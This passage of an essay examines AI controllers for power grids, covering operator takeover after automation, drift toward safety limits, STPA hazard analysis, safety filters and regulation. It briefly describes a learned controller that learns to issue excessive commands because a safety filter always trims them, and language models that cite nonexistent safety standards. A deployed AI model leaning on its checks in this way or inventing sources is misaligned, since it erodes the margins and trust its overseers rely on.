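The next table uses invented but plausible times to compare this operator with one who has been running the grid by hand all afternoon.

| Task | After AI control | After manual control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the alarm and find the line | 15 s | 5 s |
| Find out what the AI has changed | 30 s | 0 s |
| Choose a remedy | 30 s | 15 s |
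| Check it in a simulation | 20 s | 20 s |
| Telephone the wind farm | 30 s | 30 s |
| Wait for its output to fall | 30 s | 30 s |
| **Total** | **155 s** | **100 s** |

The operator who takes over from the AI finishes 35 seconds late, when the line is carrying about 1,018 megawatts. A line takes time to heat up, so this small overload isn't a disaster in itself. The greater danger is that the operator saves 30 seconds by not checking what the AI has changed, then uses a familiar remedy that no longer suits the layout and overloads a second line.

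Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The handover in this example allows less than a seventh of those 15 minutes.

In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) draw on sessions with TenneT's operators to design a procedure for a sudden outage. The AI reports the problem, and the operator looks at plans the software worked out in advance. The operator then sets a region and a time limit, such as five minutes, within which the AI searches for a better plan. This is sensible for many outages, but here the search could take longer than the whole emergency. Only the advance plan would help, and only if the software had updated it after every change to the layout.

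### Keeping people able to take over

Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift. If that takes one hour in eight and manual dispatch costs 2 percent more, total dispatch costs rise by only 0.25 percent. The bigger drawback is that a utility would allow it only in calm conditions, so operators would practice the skills they are least likely to need. Operators also can't practice by hand the tasks that take milliseconds.

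Simulators let operators rehearse a storm without risking a blackout. Bainbridge notes that a very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, while training fast reactions requires an expensive, realistic one. Because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, she recommends teaching general strategies instead of set responses. Operators of AI-managed grids could usefully practice taking over a simulated grid in a layout the AI had left behind. This training takes mostly staff time, and it is easy to cut because a reliable AI makes it look unnecessary. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training.

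**AI that proposes options.** GridOptions gives operators evidence for and against several plans. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The pooled experiments give some support for this, since most of the harm appeared when the machine chose the action. But choosing a plan from a list is easier than devising one. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) describes operators who mostly explored solutions by hand and then checked them in a simulation. A control room could preserve the skill of devising plans by having operators write down their own before they see the AI's, at least when they have hours to decide.

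**Gradual handover.** Marot, Donnot and colleagues ran a competition for grid-control software that had to warn the operator in advance when it had little confidence in its next actions (*Learning to run a power network with trust*, 2021). Each warning used up part of a limited budget representing the operator's attention, so that software could not protect its score by warning all the time. In the two-minute example, a warning 20 minutes earlier would have given the operator time to study the layout. But this works only if the software can detect situations it can't handle, and a learned controller can have high confidence in a wrong action.

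In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues propose assessing how each possible AI function would affect people's work before anyone builds the tool. The aim is to give operators a meaningful role that avoids complacency and loss of skill. A utility that did this might have to turn down some automation that would save it money.

### Would full automation be safer?

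Some tasks may be safer with no supervisor than with a supervisor who can't really supervise. Suppose an AI mishandles 10 emergencies in 1,000. An out-of-practice operator rescues 3 of those but wrongly overrides the AI in 5 that it was handling correctly:

failures with a supervisor = 10 − 3 + 5 = 12

The supervisor has made the grid less safe. A well-trained operator who prevented 6 of the 10 failures and caused 2 new ones would cut the total to 6. So the case for full automation depends on how good the supervision is, and a company can't establish that just by having a person in the control room.

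The argument for removing operators is strongest for very fast failures, such as a short circuit or the 2025 voltage rise in Spain. It is weaker for dispatch and planning, where people have minutes or hours and can still improve on the machine's choice. Removing them would also leave nobody with the experience to restart a grid after a blackout, when the AI's sensors and communication links might be down.

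Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, for failures that unfold within seconds and without warning. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Power grids already exist, but a utility can apply her rule to the controller. If the AI is safe only when a person can intervene within two minutes, the utility should not let it run the grid in closed loop.

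## How practice and learning controllers drift toward safety limits

A utility that follows Bainbridge's rule when it installs a controller can be breaking it five years later without anyone having decided to. Reserves shrink a little, staff skip a check on busy days, and nothing bad happens. Safety researchers call this drift. Drift matters for Perrow's argument because it can use up a system's slack, and so tighten its coupling, without any change to the equipment.

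### Three boundaries

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered the best-known model of drift. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as moving around inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization goes out of business; beyond the second, the staff's workload is unacceptable; beyond the third, performance is unsafe.

People keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push toward lower cost and workers toward less effort, so the work drifts away from the boundaries of economic failure and unacceptable workload and toward the boundary of unsafe performance. Safety campaigns counter this drift only while someone keeps them going.

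Backups make this drift hard to notice. When a system has several defenses, skipping one has no visible effect because the others still hold. How close one person is to the unsafe boundary therefore depends on whether other people have kept up their own defenses. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, where nobody making the decisions could see their combined effect. Truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, the ferry company took too many passengers, and its managers pressed crews to save time.

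Rasmussen concluded that the accidents at Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl were not caused by independent failures that happened to coincide. If the event that triggered each accident had not occurred, another would probably have triggered it later. Perrow saw large, avoidable mistakes at Bhopal and Chernobyl, and Rasmussen's model explains why such mistakes accumulate.

Investigators can easily apply the model too freely after an accident. If they look for departures from the rules, they will always find some because, as Rasmussen noted, nobody follows rules to the letter, and civil servants can strike simply by following every rule. To show drift, investigators need evidence that a safety margin shrank over time.

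### Two helicopters over Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The United States and its allies had banned Iraqi aircraft from the area, and controllers in an AWACS radar plane directed the allied flights. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey describe how the handling of Army helicopters had come to differ from the general rules.

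| General rule | Practice for helicopters | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fighters search the zone before other aircraft enter | Helicopters could enter earlier | They made frequent trips to a base just inside |
| Aircraft switch to the zone's radio frequency | Helicopters stayed on the frequency used outside it | They lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios |
| One AWACS controller hands aircraft entering the zone to another | The first controller kept the helicopters | They usually stayed near the edge, so two handovers probably seemed wasteful |

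Each practice made sense while the helicopters stayed near the edge of the zone. That day they flew deep into it, where mountains hid them from radar and their symbol disappeared from the AWACS screens. The F-15 pilots detected slow aircraft, got no reliable electronic reply and twice reported the contact. Nobody told them that friendly helicopters were in the area. On a fast pass, the lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks, which carried extra fuel tanks, for Iraqi helicopters. He took a vague radio call from the other pilot as agreement, and both fired.

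The US Army officer Scott Snook named this process practical drift, the slow movement of everyday practice away from written procedure. Drift is especially dangerous when groups adapt separately and each assumes the others have not changed. For example, the head of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopters' flight schedules. The operation's commander flew with that squadron and assumed every squadron had the schedules, but the F-15 pilots did not.

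Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, called the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization". The hidden interactions support him, but the coupling was looser than that label implies. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that officials saw no need for haste because the helicopters threatened nobody. The pilots had time to find out more but didn't use it. They also didn't report the unidentified aircraft, as the rules required, to an officer aboard the AWACS who had the authority to stop the attack.

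### When the standard itself moves

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Hot gas had escaped through the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in a booster rocket. Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken rules to meet the schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts learning from the archives that the actions a presidential commission had mistaken for violations followed NASA's own procedures, complete with signed waivers.

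After a flight damaged the O-rings, engineers analyzed the damage and classed it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight succeeded, that judgement became a precedent, so they accepted more damage the following time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Managers and engineers mostly agreed at each step, and even the engineers who opposed Challenger's final launch had agreed to the earlier decisions. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the contractor's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, and that it was 36°F at liftoff.

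These three accounts overlap, but they call for different checks.

| | Rasmussen's migration | Practical drift | Normalization of deviance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What moves | Work as a whole | Everyday practice | The standard for acceptable risk |
| Main cause | Pressure to save money and effort | Local adaptation | Past success |
| Do people break rules? | Sometimes | Often, without seeing it that way | Mostly not |
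| What would reveal it | Measuring the remaining margin | Comparing practice with procedure | Comparing today's standard with the original |

An audit of compliance might have caught much of the trouble in Iraq. At NASA it would have found the paperwork in order.

### A thousand quiet days

Past success persuades people because savings appear at once, while added risk may take decades to show. Suppose a thinner margin brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure each day. The chance of 1,000 days without one is:

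(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

So about 90 percent of utilities that cut their margin this far would have a clean record after nearly three years. With a tenth of the risk, the figure would be 99 percent. A manager who first thought the two risks equally likely should be only 52 percent confident in the lower one after a clean record of that length. Ruling out the higher risk at 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 clean days, or 82 years.

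The record is even more misleading if managers respond to it by cutting reserves. Suppose the daily risk of failure starts at 1 in 100,000, and after every 100 quiet days the utility trims its reserve enough to double the risk. It still has a 36 percent chance of reaching day 1,000 without a failure. It would then have its longest clean record yet, even though the daily risk had risen to about 1 in 195.

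### What changes when a controller optimizes

Rasmussen's pressures are a metaphor from physics when applied to people, but they apply much more literally to a learned controller, because training repeatedly adjusts its rule in whatever direction raises its score. If the score rewards low cost and doesn't account for spare capacity, training does nothing to preserve that capacity.

Conventional optimizers also push equipment to its limits. When costs and limits are linear, as in simple versions of the dispatch problem, a cheapest solution always lies on the edge of what the limits allow. Suppose operators have always kept a line below 85 percent of its rating because one of them remembers a meter that reads low, but nobody wrote this down. Software given only the official rating may load the line to 100 percent on its first day without breaking any rule. People might have taken years to use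 up the same margin, and some of them would have known why it was there.

Optimizers also tend to pick options whose estimates are too high. Suppose ten lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts, and the estimate for each is right on average but typically off by 50. If the software always sends extra power down the line with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 77 megawatts too high on average.

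Simulated grids already provide small examples. Van der Sar and colleagues' learned controller did much better in quiet runs when it had trained without surprise outages. A utility that compared controllers only on quiet days would therefore choose the one less prepared for outages. Krame Kadurha and colleagues also gave up spare routes for a better score by keeping lines disconnected. People designed that strategy, so it is evidence about badly chosen scores rather than about learning.

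### Selling the spare capacity

Power companies have strong reasons to use margins they once left alone. *Smarter controls could make room for 330 GW on existing power grids* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency estimates better monitoring and power-flow controls could fit up to 330 gigawatts of additional generation, storage and demand onto existing grids. Connecting as much by expanding the networks would cost about $100 billion. AI is only one way to use the grid more fully. Panelists quoted in *Utility, tech officials see opportunities to increase grid utilization* (Martucci, 2026) said that specialized AI models could help, but that the industry already has the basic tools.

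Line ratings are the clearest case. A line's limit depends on how hot it gets, so in simplified form:

highest safe current = √[(heat lost to the air − heat gained from the sun) ÷ resistance]

If wind raises the net cooling by 44 percent, the line can carry 20 percent more current. A traditional static rating always assumes poor cooling, so it leaves capacity unused on most days. Adjusting the rating for air temperature, as US federal rules now require, often adds 5 to 15 percent to capacity, according to ACORE's *Ambient-Adjusted Ratings and Dynamic Line Ratings*. Dynamic ratings, which also account for wind and other local conditions, often add 10 to 40 percent or more.

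Forecasts of these ratings can be too high. *Probabilistic Dynamic Line Rating with Line Graph Convolutional LSTM* (2025) compared several methods. A standard neural network that gave a single best estimate overestimated the line's capacity nearly half the time, as expected of an estimate aimed at the middle of the likely values. The static rating, which is supposed to be safe, was too high only about 3 percent of the time, but the line's true capacity did fall below it during one spell of bad weather.

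Operators therefore use a deliberately low forecast, such as one with only a 1 percent chance of exceeding the true rating. For hourly ratings, that means about 88 overestimated hours a year. Allowing a 10 percent chance frees more capacity but raises the count to 876. An overestimate does harm only if the line is also heavily loaded, but spare capacity tends to get used. The forecast can also drop at short notice, and operators must then move power off the line. *Integration of New Technology Considering the Trade-Offs Between Operational Benefits and Risks*, a study of two lines on Long Island, weighs the extra capacity against these last-minute downgrades and the work they create.

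Dynamic ratings can also make a grid safer. EPRI's *Dynamic Line Rating* (2024) points out that they can improve engineers' knowledge of how hot a line gets and how far it hangs above the ground. Rasmussen would probably have approved, because he thought working close to a known boundary could be safer than demanding a wide margin, which people under pressure eat into in unpredictable ways. Whether a dynamic rating adds risk therefore depends on how accurate it is and whether the utility keeps some of the capacity it reveals in reserve.

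Flexible data centers involve a similar trade. *The Fastest New Capacity Is the Grid You Already Have* (Larson, 2026) lists flexible grid connections among the ways to use idle capacity sooner than companies can build new lines. Suppose an area can receive 10,000 megawatts and its peak demand is 9,500. The utility connects a 1,000-megawatt data center that promises to cut its demand by 700 megawatts at the peak. If the cut works, 200 megawatts remain spare. If it fails, the area is 500 short. The original 500-megawatt margin required no action at the peak, but the new margin depends on a request reaching the data center and software carrying it out.

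### Constraints, filters and limits on retraining

Engineers have technical answers to a controller that uses up its margins. One is to put the limit into the training. In constrained learning, the controller looks for the rule that will:

maximize average reward, subject to average violation ≤ a set allowance

A limit on average overload still allows large individual overloads. An average of 1 megawatt per step, for example, permits a single overload of 1,000 megawatts every 1,000 steps. A hard constraint forbids every violation, but a trained controller may still violate it in conditions it wasn't trained on.

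A safety filter deals with this by checking each action before it reaches the equipment. If an action would come too close to the limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest acceptable one. A common form of the test is:

margin after the action ≥ (1 − a) × margin now

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the controller may approach the limit. If a line with a 1,000-megawatt limit is carrying 940 megawatts and a is 0.25, the margin is 60 megawatts. The next step must leave a margin of at least 45, so the flow can rise to at most 955. If the controller's action would raise the flow to 990, the filter limits it to 955. The flow can approach 1,000 but never exceed it, provided that the prediction is right and some acceptable action exists.

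Now suppose the wind has dropped and the line's true limit is 950 megawatts. The filter still allows 955, which overloads the line while the display shows 45 megawatts to spare. Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and a filter is a control system too. It depends on engineers having identified the boundary and being able to measure it, and to track it if it moves. In Spain in 2025, the dangerous voltage depended partly on protection settings inside other companies' power plants. Some of those settings were stricter than the rules required, so a filter that used the official limits would have been wrong at those plants.

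Filters can also encourage drift. A controller that trains with a filter in place may learn to issue excessive commands every time, because the filter always trims them. Its results look good until the filter goes out of service. Utilities should count how often the filter intervenes, because a rising count is an early warning even if the line never exceeds its limit.

Limiting how far each retrained version of a controller may depart from the one before does not prevent gradual drift. If ten successive versions each load a line 2 percent more heavily, the total increase is 22 percent. Departures accumulated in the same way before the *Challenger* accident, as each one accepted became a precedent for the next. The remedy is to compare every version with the original as well as with its predecessor. Training data can add to the problem, because records from years without a failure contain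 no case in which the reserve was needed, and a controller that learns from them may treat it as waste.

### Who moved the limit?

Freezing a controller stops its rule from drifting, but the people who tune it can still gradually move the system toward its safety limits. They can choose a less cautious forecast, raise the filter's limit or start counting a data center's promised cut in power use as a reserve.

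| | Drift in the controller | Drift in the organization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | The learned rule | Limits, targets, staffing and exceptions |
| How to detect it | Run the same difficult scenarios on every version | Compare current settings and waivers with the original safety case |
| What stops it | Freezing the rule, or a fixed filter | Someone outside the production side who can refuse a change |

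*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies building advanced AI are prone to organizational drift because of commercial pressure, trust in past success, safety information that never reaches decision-makers, and weak outside oversight. The paper concedes that its three historical cases show how drift works but don't establish how often it ends in disaster. It is about AI developers, but at least the first two factors also affect a utility's managers. Two of its recommendations would suit a control room: fresh safety evidence for each new system, and a written reply to every safety objection.

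Drift in an organization is more dangerous when its controller is an optimizer. If managers raise a transmission line's limit from 1,000 to 1,050 megawatts after a year without problems, cautious operators might take months to use the extra 50, and might notice something odd along the way. An optimizer can use all of it at the next five-minute dispatch. Utilities should therefore treat a change to a limit as seriously as a change to the controller, by testing it in simulation, introducing it in steps and recording who approved it and why.

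## Hazard analysis for systems with machine-learning parts

A safety filter enforces only the limits that engineers give it, so someone has to work out beforehand which actions could be dangerous. Engineers call this hazard analysis. Its older methods mostly look for parts that might break. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues argue that these methods miss a class of accidents, and that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers made a similar mistake.

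### Safe is not the same as reliable

Leveson and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a part does what its specification says, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can have one without the other. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to signal touchdown, so that the software could shut off the engines. Unfolding the legs during the descent produced false signals. Engineers expected this, but nobody put it in the software's requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs, engines and software had all met their specifications.

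Perrow could count the missing requirement as a design failure, so this dispute is partly about words. But it has practical consequences, because a second computer running the same software would also have shut off the engines. Leveson and colleagues rank backups among the least effective and most expensive safety measures, and prefer to remove the hazard.

They also object that Perrow rated whole industries, although engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled each design is. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred some systems' positions on his chart from how often they had accidents. The organizations that high-reliability researchers studied had stable technology and few goals that competed with safety, unlike a power company that is installing new software to cut costs.

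Their alternative treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when nothing keeps the system within its safety constraints, such as "the power must never be on while the access door is open". A device, a procedure, a manager or a regulator can enforce a constraint, and people can design all of these controls.

### STPA on a controller that switches lines

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which turns this idea into a four-step procedure. In a small invented example, wind farms send a city 300 megawatts over line A and then line B, and another 500 over line C. A gas plant adds 650 megawatts to B. Each line can carry 900 megawatts, so B is overloaded at 950. A learned controller can relieve B by taking A out of service, which sends all 800 megawatts of wind power over C.

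| | Line A | Line B | Line C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A in service | 300 | 950 | 500 |
| A out of service | 0 | 650 | 800 |

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that somebody involved can't accept, such as a death or a blackout. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Designers must be able to influence it, so a storm doesn't count. This grid has three hazards: a line carries more than its rating, the wind region loses its last connection to the city, and a line is live while people are working on it.

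The analysts draw the **control structure**, which shows who can command what and what information comes back. Here the operator sets limits for the controller, the controller commands the breakers on A, and sensors report flows and breaker positions. Maintenance crews can also take lines out of service, and the gas plant has its own controls. The drawing alone may reveal a problem, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same equipment.

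**Unsafe control actions.** A command that is safe in one situation can be dangerous in another, so the analysts look for situations in which it would be dangerous for the controller to do any of four things: not give the command, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The last applies only to actions that have a duration. Opening a breaker has none, so the table lists the action as "hold line A out of service", which lasts until the controller reconnects the line.

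| Type | Unsafe action | Hazard | Design requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The controller leaves A in service while B carries 950 megawatts | Overload on B | If B stays above 900 megawatts for two minutes, a fixed rule cuts the gas plant's output |
| Given wrongly | It takes A out while C is already out | Wind region cut off | An interlock keeps A connected whenever C is out |
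| Mistimed | It takes A out after the wind farms' output has risen to 950 megawatts | Overload on C | Just before the breaker opens, a separate calculation from current readings must show that C will stay below 900 |
| Stopped too soon | It reconnects A while a crew is repairing the line | Live line | Nothing can reconnect A until the crew removes its own lock |

Holding A out too long is also dangerous because the wind may pick up and overload C, so the separate calculation has to keep running as long as A is out.

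The engineers also need to check the requirements against each other. If C fails, the interlock keeps A connected and B has to carry 1,450 megawatts. The fixed rule would have to cut the gas plant's output by 550 megawatts, and two minutes is too long to wait with an overload that large. The engineers would need a faster rule for this case, probably one that also cuts the wind farms' output.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. The controller might take A out while C is out because C's breaker reports the last command it received instead of its actual position, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island. Another controller might take C out in the same second. The analysts also consider correct commands that never take effect, for instance because a breaker sticks. Each scenario can lead to a new requirement, such as a sensor that measures the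 breaker's position directly.

STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts list an unsafe action even if a safeguard against it exists. For example, crews lock breakers before they work on a line, but the analysis still includes the danger to them because a lock can fail or someone can forget to use it.

### What a learned controller adds

Every controller needs a model of the process it controls. In a conventional program, this may be a list of the power lines in service, which engineers can compare with the real grid. A learned controller's model is implicit in its parameters, so engineers have to test how the controller behaves when a particular line is out of service.

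*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI and lists four conditions for control. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. Dobbe adds that people who supervise an AI also need a model of how the AI behaves. He warns against relying on the AI to respect every constraint, because training makes bad outputs less likely without ruling them out. For the same reason, all four requirements in the table work outside the learned controller.

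The cause of an unsafe action may also lie in the controller's training. If the simulator used for training never disconnected C, the controller had no chance to learn what to do without it. Yet 29 of the 31 papers that Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) modeled only the system in operation. Their own version of STPA, DeepSTPA, extends the control structure to include data collection, training and the layers of the neural network.

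For a utility, extending the analysis to training is more useful than extending it to the inside of the neural network. Looking inside helps only if people can tell the layers' functions apart. The extension to training treats the engineers who train the controller as controllers themselves, whose unsafe actions include leaving storms out of the data or retraining too late after a new line opens. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) analyzed a medical system this way, from data collection to use in the clinic.

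Retraining the controller also makes part of the analysis out of date. The interlock works the same way for every version, but the reasons a version might issue a bad command can change, so engineers have to repeat the tests for those causes after each retraining.

### Testing a drone in the wind

Unfamiliar conditions are the hardest part of the analysis because nobody can list them all. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of the reasoning about causes with experiments. It divides a learned controller's task into phases, disturbs each phase with, for example, wind or sensor noise, and uses the failures to set operating limits and improve training.

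They tried this on a simulated delivery drone that had to fly around a tree.

| Wind | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 meters per second | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Even in still air, where every flight succeeded, the drone came closer to the tree than the required minimum of 0.25 meters. The success rate alone would not have shown this hazard, which is a good reason to define hazards separately from losses.

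The limits that Senczyszyn and colleagues drew from the tests are less convincing. They judged the drone safe in winds up to 4.5 meters per second, where it failed one time in twenty. In still air it succeeded in all 20 flights, but that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 percent. A controller that switches power lines would need far more tests and a much stricter standard. They planned further training in wind but did not report whether it helped, and they acknowledge that their method may not find every loss scenario.

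### Is STPA better than the older methods?

Two older methods are still common. Failure modes and effects analysis examines what would happen if each part failed. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Neither is well suited to accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every part worked. Slides from 2018 by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, make a similar distinction and add that the first method also spends effort on failures that harm nobody.

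Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Some comparisons were strong tests because a real accident had already happened, the analysts had not been told about it, and only STPA found the cause. But Leveson invented STPA, and their handbook gives no figures for these comparisons. A longer list of scenarios is also not necessarily better, since engineers have to deal with every item on it.

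The effort STPA requires is also disputed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labor-intensive and says it needs experts, so several groups have tried giving some of the work to language models.

### Language models as analysts

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to look for unsafe control actions in a car's emergency brake and in software that manages electricity demand. ChatGPT was not reliable enough on its own, but experts who repeatedly exchanged ideas with it might do better than experts working alone. Prompts written specifically for STPA made its answers more relevant but less comprehensive. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) also found weaknesses in analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced without help.

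Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but newer studies still find gaps. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), recall on an STPA task, the share of items in the reference answers that the models found, leveled off at about 92 percent. Asking more times added more false items. Recall doesn't measure whether the models found dangers missing from the reference answers.

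Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, tried to make omissions harder. For every command and every type of unsafe action, their software creates an empty slot, which the model must fill or justify leaving blank. But the model also writes the list of controllers from which the software makes the slots, so a controller it overlooks gets no slots. An engineer should therefore check the control structure before anything else. Tetteh and colleagues also warn that without safeguards such tools cite safety standards that don't exist and write constraints too vague to test.

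### Can analysts find what nobody imagined?

Perrow would likely object that an analysis finds only the interactions someone can imagine. Leveson and Thomas say their four types of unsafe action are provably complete, but this doesn't make the list of dangerous situations complete. Outages, weather, demand and other controllers can combine in far too many ways to check, so analysts have to guess which combinations matter.

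Analysts can also miss interactions because of where they draw the system's boundary. The handbook advises them to include the parts that the designers have some control over. A data center owner who followed this advice before the 2024 event, in which data centers switched to batteries together, would have studied only one site and probably judged the switch to batteries safe.

The best reply is that engineers can set a constraint by identifying the dangerous state, without foreseeing every way the controller could reach it. The interlock keeps A connected when C is out, whether the controller had a bad reading, poor training or a malicious instruction. There are also far fewer dangerous states than paths to them, and the handbook suggests listing no more than about seven to ten hazards for a whole system.

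This weakens Perrow's argument for inevitability but doesn't defeat it, because whatever enforces a constraint is another part that can interact with the rest. The interlock, for example, works only if its reading of C's position is correct. A constraint that prevents one hazard can also create another. Leveson and colleagues describe pilots who correctly broke off a landing and then came too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. In the 2025 blackout in Spain, protective equipment disconnected power plants to enforce a sensible constraint on each one, but the disconnections raised the voltage on the rest of the grid.

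*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that people knew about the hazards behind many famous disasters and didn't act on them. Better analysis wouldn't have prevented those accidents unless someone had the authority to insist on changes.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The Act does not prescribe a method such as STPA, and it requires analysis only of known and reasonably foreseeable risks, which leaves out the unforeseen interactions that most worried Perrow.

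These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for critical infrastructure and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

The introductory notes to the 2024 text of the EU AI Act describe safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. A company could therefore argue that an AI that runs the grid, rather than protecting it, is not a safety component. The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes through continued learning that the provider specified at the first assessment. If the provider describes those changes vaguely, a learned controller's behavior could change a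 great deal without another assessment.

Official guidance deals more directly with industrial equipment. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators to learn how AI can fail, decide whether they need it for the task, assign responsibility for it, and keep human oversight and a fail-safe. It also warns that models can become less accurate as conditions change and that staff can lose their manual skills. The guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether regulators and customers insist on it.

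## Making targets smaller and less concentrated

Engineers use hazard analysis to prevent accidents, but Perrow expected even the best prevention to fall short. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), he proposed limiting the harm any one failure could do by shrinking the "targets", his term for chemical stores, crowded floodplains and dominant companies.

This remedy doesn't depend on normal accident theory. A smaller tank of chlorine does less harm whether it leaks because of a hidden interaction, a rusty valve, a hurricane or a bomb.

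### Three kinds of concentration

Perrow worried about concentrations of energy (explosive, toxic or flammable material, and dams), of people in risky places, and of economic and political power. He thought power usually came first. Large companies get the rules weakened, and hazardous material then piles up, often where people live.

Perrow's clearest example is the 90-ton tank cars that carried chlorine through American cities. He wrote that a release could endanger up to seven million people. Stockton's (2007) review of the book compares Perrow's proposals with the government's plan for freight rail. Perrow wanted to keep such trains away from major cities and put less of the chemical in each shipment. The government proposed secure storage areas, faster movement and fewer unattended cars, which would not change how much gas can escape from one car.

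Making targets smaller isn't always possible or useful. Perrow accepted that people would go on settling in earthquake zones, and that the size of the target hardly matters in an epidemic. Dispersal also has to put sites out of reach of the same hazard. After the Fukushima accident, Perrow (2011) argued that clustering the reactors had raised the danger sixfold and that spreading them out would have cost little, but a single tsunami might still have hit six plants along the same stretch of coast.

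### Modules and giants

Perrow's alternative to concentration was a network of modules that work together but can each survive the failure of another. He contrasted this with a large, vertically integrated organization, which performs every step itself and in which each step depends on the others.

In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow compares two 19th-century American textile industries of about equal size. New England had huge mills that owned their towns and water supply. These mills were efficient and very profitable, but their technology stagnated, and a fire, flood or recession could be disastrous. Philadelphia had small family firms. When one ran out of orders, its workers moved to another nearby, and inventions spread quickly.

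The comparison is good evidence that a network can absorb the loss of one member. It is weaker evidence about shocks that hit every member, since both industries declined when foreign competition and cheaper southern labor arrived. Unlike generators on a grid, Philadelphia's mills also didn't have to run in step with each other.

Perrow thought the power grid and the internet were already networks but were under pressure to consolidate. He blamed the 2003 blackout on concentration in the power industry, which had left the grid so badly managed that lines sagged into trees. He wrote that breaking up the industry would "barely decrease efficiency".

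I find this only half convincing. FirstEnergy did neglect its trees, but the clues that afternoon were also scattered among four organizations, and a more fragmented industry might have scattered them further. Schuler (2004) notes that the blackout led to calls for far more regional coordination. He calls the American system a "hodge-podge" in which decisions are decentralized nationally but the systems are highly centralized locally, so whether the grid counts as a network depends on the scale.

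Perrow's internet example has held up better. Millions of people and companies owned the computers, but most of the machines ran Microsoft Windows, a situation he called a "monoculture". In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The airlines, hospitals and banks that owned them had little in common except the software.

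### What AI concentrates

**Data-center clusters.** The data centers that switched to backup power in July 2026 made up about 40 percent of the 10 gigawatts of large computing sites that PJM serves. Their location mattered as well as their shared settings, because the voltage would hardly have dipped at a site several hundred miles from the damaged line.

A cloud region is a group of data centers that one provider runs in one area. Amazon's October 2025 outage began in its Northern Virginia region, in the same part of the country as the 2026 power disturbance. A utility there that ran its control software in the local cloud region would be exposed to both kinds of failure. Pendleton and colleagues warned in January 2024 about the concentration of essential systems in "a handful of massive cloud companies", and they think several large outages since then have confirmed the warning.

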